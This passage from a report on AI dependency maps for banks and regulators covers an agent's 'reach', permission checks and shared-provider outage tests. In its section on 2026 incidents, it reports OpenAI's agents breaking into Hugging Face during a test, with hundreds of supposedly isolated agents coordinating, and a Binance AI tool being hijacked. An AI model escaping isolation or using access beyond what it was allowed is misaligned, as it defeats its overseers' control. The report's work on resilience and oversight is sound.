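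Regular testing would shorten the delay. Suppose the screening tool normally catches 95% of suspicious payments. Each week the bank runs 100 known suspicious payments through it and investigates if the tool catches fewer than 90. A tool still catching 95% would fail this test by chance about once in 87 weeks. If a new model caught only 80%, the bank would have more than a 99% chance of detecting the drop in the first week. Shelby notes that such monitoring is harder when the model belongs to someone else, but this test needs only the tool's answers.

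### Dependence and reach

The bank's 10 points measure its dependence on P, meaning how much of its work would stop if P became unavailable. They don't measure an AI system's reach, which is how much of the bank's work the system could damage while running normally.

The bank's coding agent can change the software for deployment, payment screening and regulatory reporting. Its reach is 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 of 18, or 72%. Regulatory reporting uses no AI, so an inventory of AI uses would not list it, and an outage at P would not affect it. But the agent could introduce an error into the reporting software on a normal working day, and the bank could send its regulator wrong figures for months.

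Dependence and reach need different remedies, as the bank's options show.

| What the bank does | Points lost if P stops | Points the agent can change directly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 13 |
| Rehearses releasing software by hand | 5 | 13 |
| Removes the agent's access to the screening and reporting software | 10 | 5 |
| Does both | 5 | 5 |

If the coding agent ran on another company's model, the bank would depend less on P, but the agent would have the same access as before and its reach would still be 13.

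Even 13 may be too low, because the bank uses the deployment software to release new versions of its other programs. If the agent can alter that software, a mistake or an attack could spread to any program released through it, possibly including lending and customer service. The agent's indirect reach would then be all 18 points. Removing the agent's access to the screening and reporting software would achieve little unless somebody else had to approve changes to the deployment software.

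A real system shows the opposite pattern. The FSB's June report describes an agent at a large bank that looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to catch them. It has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, but the bank's fraud team approves each rule before it takes effect. The agent's reach is therefore zero on paper, but the bank probably depends on it more than before. If the agent stopped, the existing rules would keep working, but the team would have to spot new frauds without it. Approval protects the bank only while the team reads the rules properly, and the FSB lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as a common misconception.

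Shelby's two measures, importance and ease of replacement, would miss most of this. If staff could release software by hand, the coding agent would look manageable, however much it could change. Shelby does advise firms to limit what autonomous systems can affect and to give them narrow, short-lived access. Kurtz and Krawiecka also recommend granting access for one task and withdrawing it when the task ends. An agent with ten minutes of access per release can still cause harm, but an attacker who steals its login has far less time to use it.

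### Three events from 2026

Three of the year's best-known security incidents differ in how much a map like this would have helped. They mostly test the map's permissions field, because none of them was an outage at an AI supplier.

In late October hackers stole more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Futurism's November report on the exchange's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. A map entry showing what the tool could do and who could restrict it might have led somebody to narrow its access beforehand. That would have addressed only one step of the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the other steps needed no AI. A map also would not have helped if managers had seen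 the entry and decided that the tool needed all its permissions.

The same month, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them with the help of AI models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). An AI dependency map would not have listed PHP, because a website can run on it without using any AI. To respond, a company needed a list of its ordinary software, showing which servers ran PHP and in which version. The importance ratings would still have helped it choose which servers to repair first. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that some organisations, including the BBC, temporarily limited access to their sites. Because other people can use AI to find such flaws, even companies that don't use AI may need a software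 inventory more urgently.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The entry for this danger would have been in OpenAI's map. Hugging Face's map could not have shown it, because the agents belonged to another company and Hugging Face had given them no permissions. Even OpenAI's entry might have been wrong. If its staff had filled in the permissions field from the design of the test, they would have written that the agents could reach nothing outside the test. But METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

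The permissions field, like the fallback field, should therefore record what somebody has checked. The fictional bank could log in with the coding agent's account and try to change the lending software. If that works, the agent's direct reach is 16 instead of 13, whatever the settings were meant to allow.

### What a regulator could do with many maps

Shelby's method covers only a single firm, and Shelby describes the link between one firm's dependence and the whole sector's as an open problem. A regulator that collected firms' maps could work on this problem, starting with the providers that firms have in common.

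In 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) listed measures that authorities could calculate from such data, including the number of critical AI services that rely on one provider or a closely connected group, the share of the sector's assets held by firms that use outside AI for critical operations, and the time firms would need to switch. The FSB also cited British surveys in which the three most-used model providers made up 44% of the providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses implemented by outside suppliers as highly important to their business. The maps would combine data on which providers firms use with data on how important each use is, so a regulator could see whether the most-used providers also supported critical work.

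The maps would have to follow common rules. The FSB found that some firms that buy a model and modify it call the result a third-party model, while others call it their own. If half the banks used each label, a regulator would count only half of the provider's customers. Requiring every bank to name the company that trained the original model would solve this. The regulator could also compare the maps with public data like that of Cen and colleagues. If a bank's screening supplier has announced that it uses P but the bank's map does not mention P, the regulator could question the bank.

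Some shared suppliers are not AI companies. Participants in a workshop held by Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, noted that payment platforms may also use AI tools, which could expose every bank connected to them. Those platforms would need to map their own AI dependencies, or the banks' maps would not show them.

Once a regulator knew which provider mattered most, it could organise a joint outage test. Suppose twelve banks use provider P for payment screening, and each has successfully tested switching to provider Q. Each bank needs to screen 40 payments a second, and Q has spare capacity for 200. If P fails for all twelve, they need 480 payments a second between them, so Q can serve only five banks and the other seven can't screen payments. Even Q may not know that all twelve have chosen it as their backup.

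The regulator could begin by adding up the figures on paper and hold a live test only where the total exceeds the spare capacity. Real outages also provide evidence without a test. The FSB cited a working paper that found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume and price swings. After each outage, a regulator with maps could check whether the functions that failed were the ones the maps had marked.

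Maps would also need events that trigger an update. The FSB reported that fewer than half of the authorities it surveyed collected AI data every year, and that none did so more often. Between annual reports, a bank could be required to revise an entry when:

- an agent gains a permission
- a supplier changes the model inside a product, or the company it gets the model from
- the bank cuts the staff or equipment that a fallback needs
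- a rehearsal fails, or a test shows that the AI's answers have got worse

Mengesha and colleagues similarly recommend that governments revisit their plans for AI crises whenever conditions cross "pre-agreed signposts". The bank controls three of the four triggers, but relies on the supplier to learn of model changes. The contract should therefore require notice, with weekly tests to catch unannounced changes. The regulator could also have its own triggers. After a serious incident at P, for example, it could ask only the banks that list P for new entries.

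The regulator could find shared providers, plan outage tests and choose which banks to visit without holding account and permission details. The invented bank would need to send only the importance ratings, the provider names, the result of each rehearsal, and the two totals of 10 and 13. An examiner could check the permissions at the bank. Provider names would be less useful to a thief than those details, since Cen and colleagues found thousands of supplier relationships in press releases and news stories.
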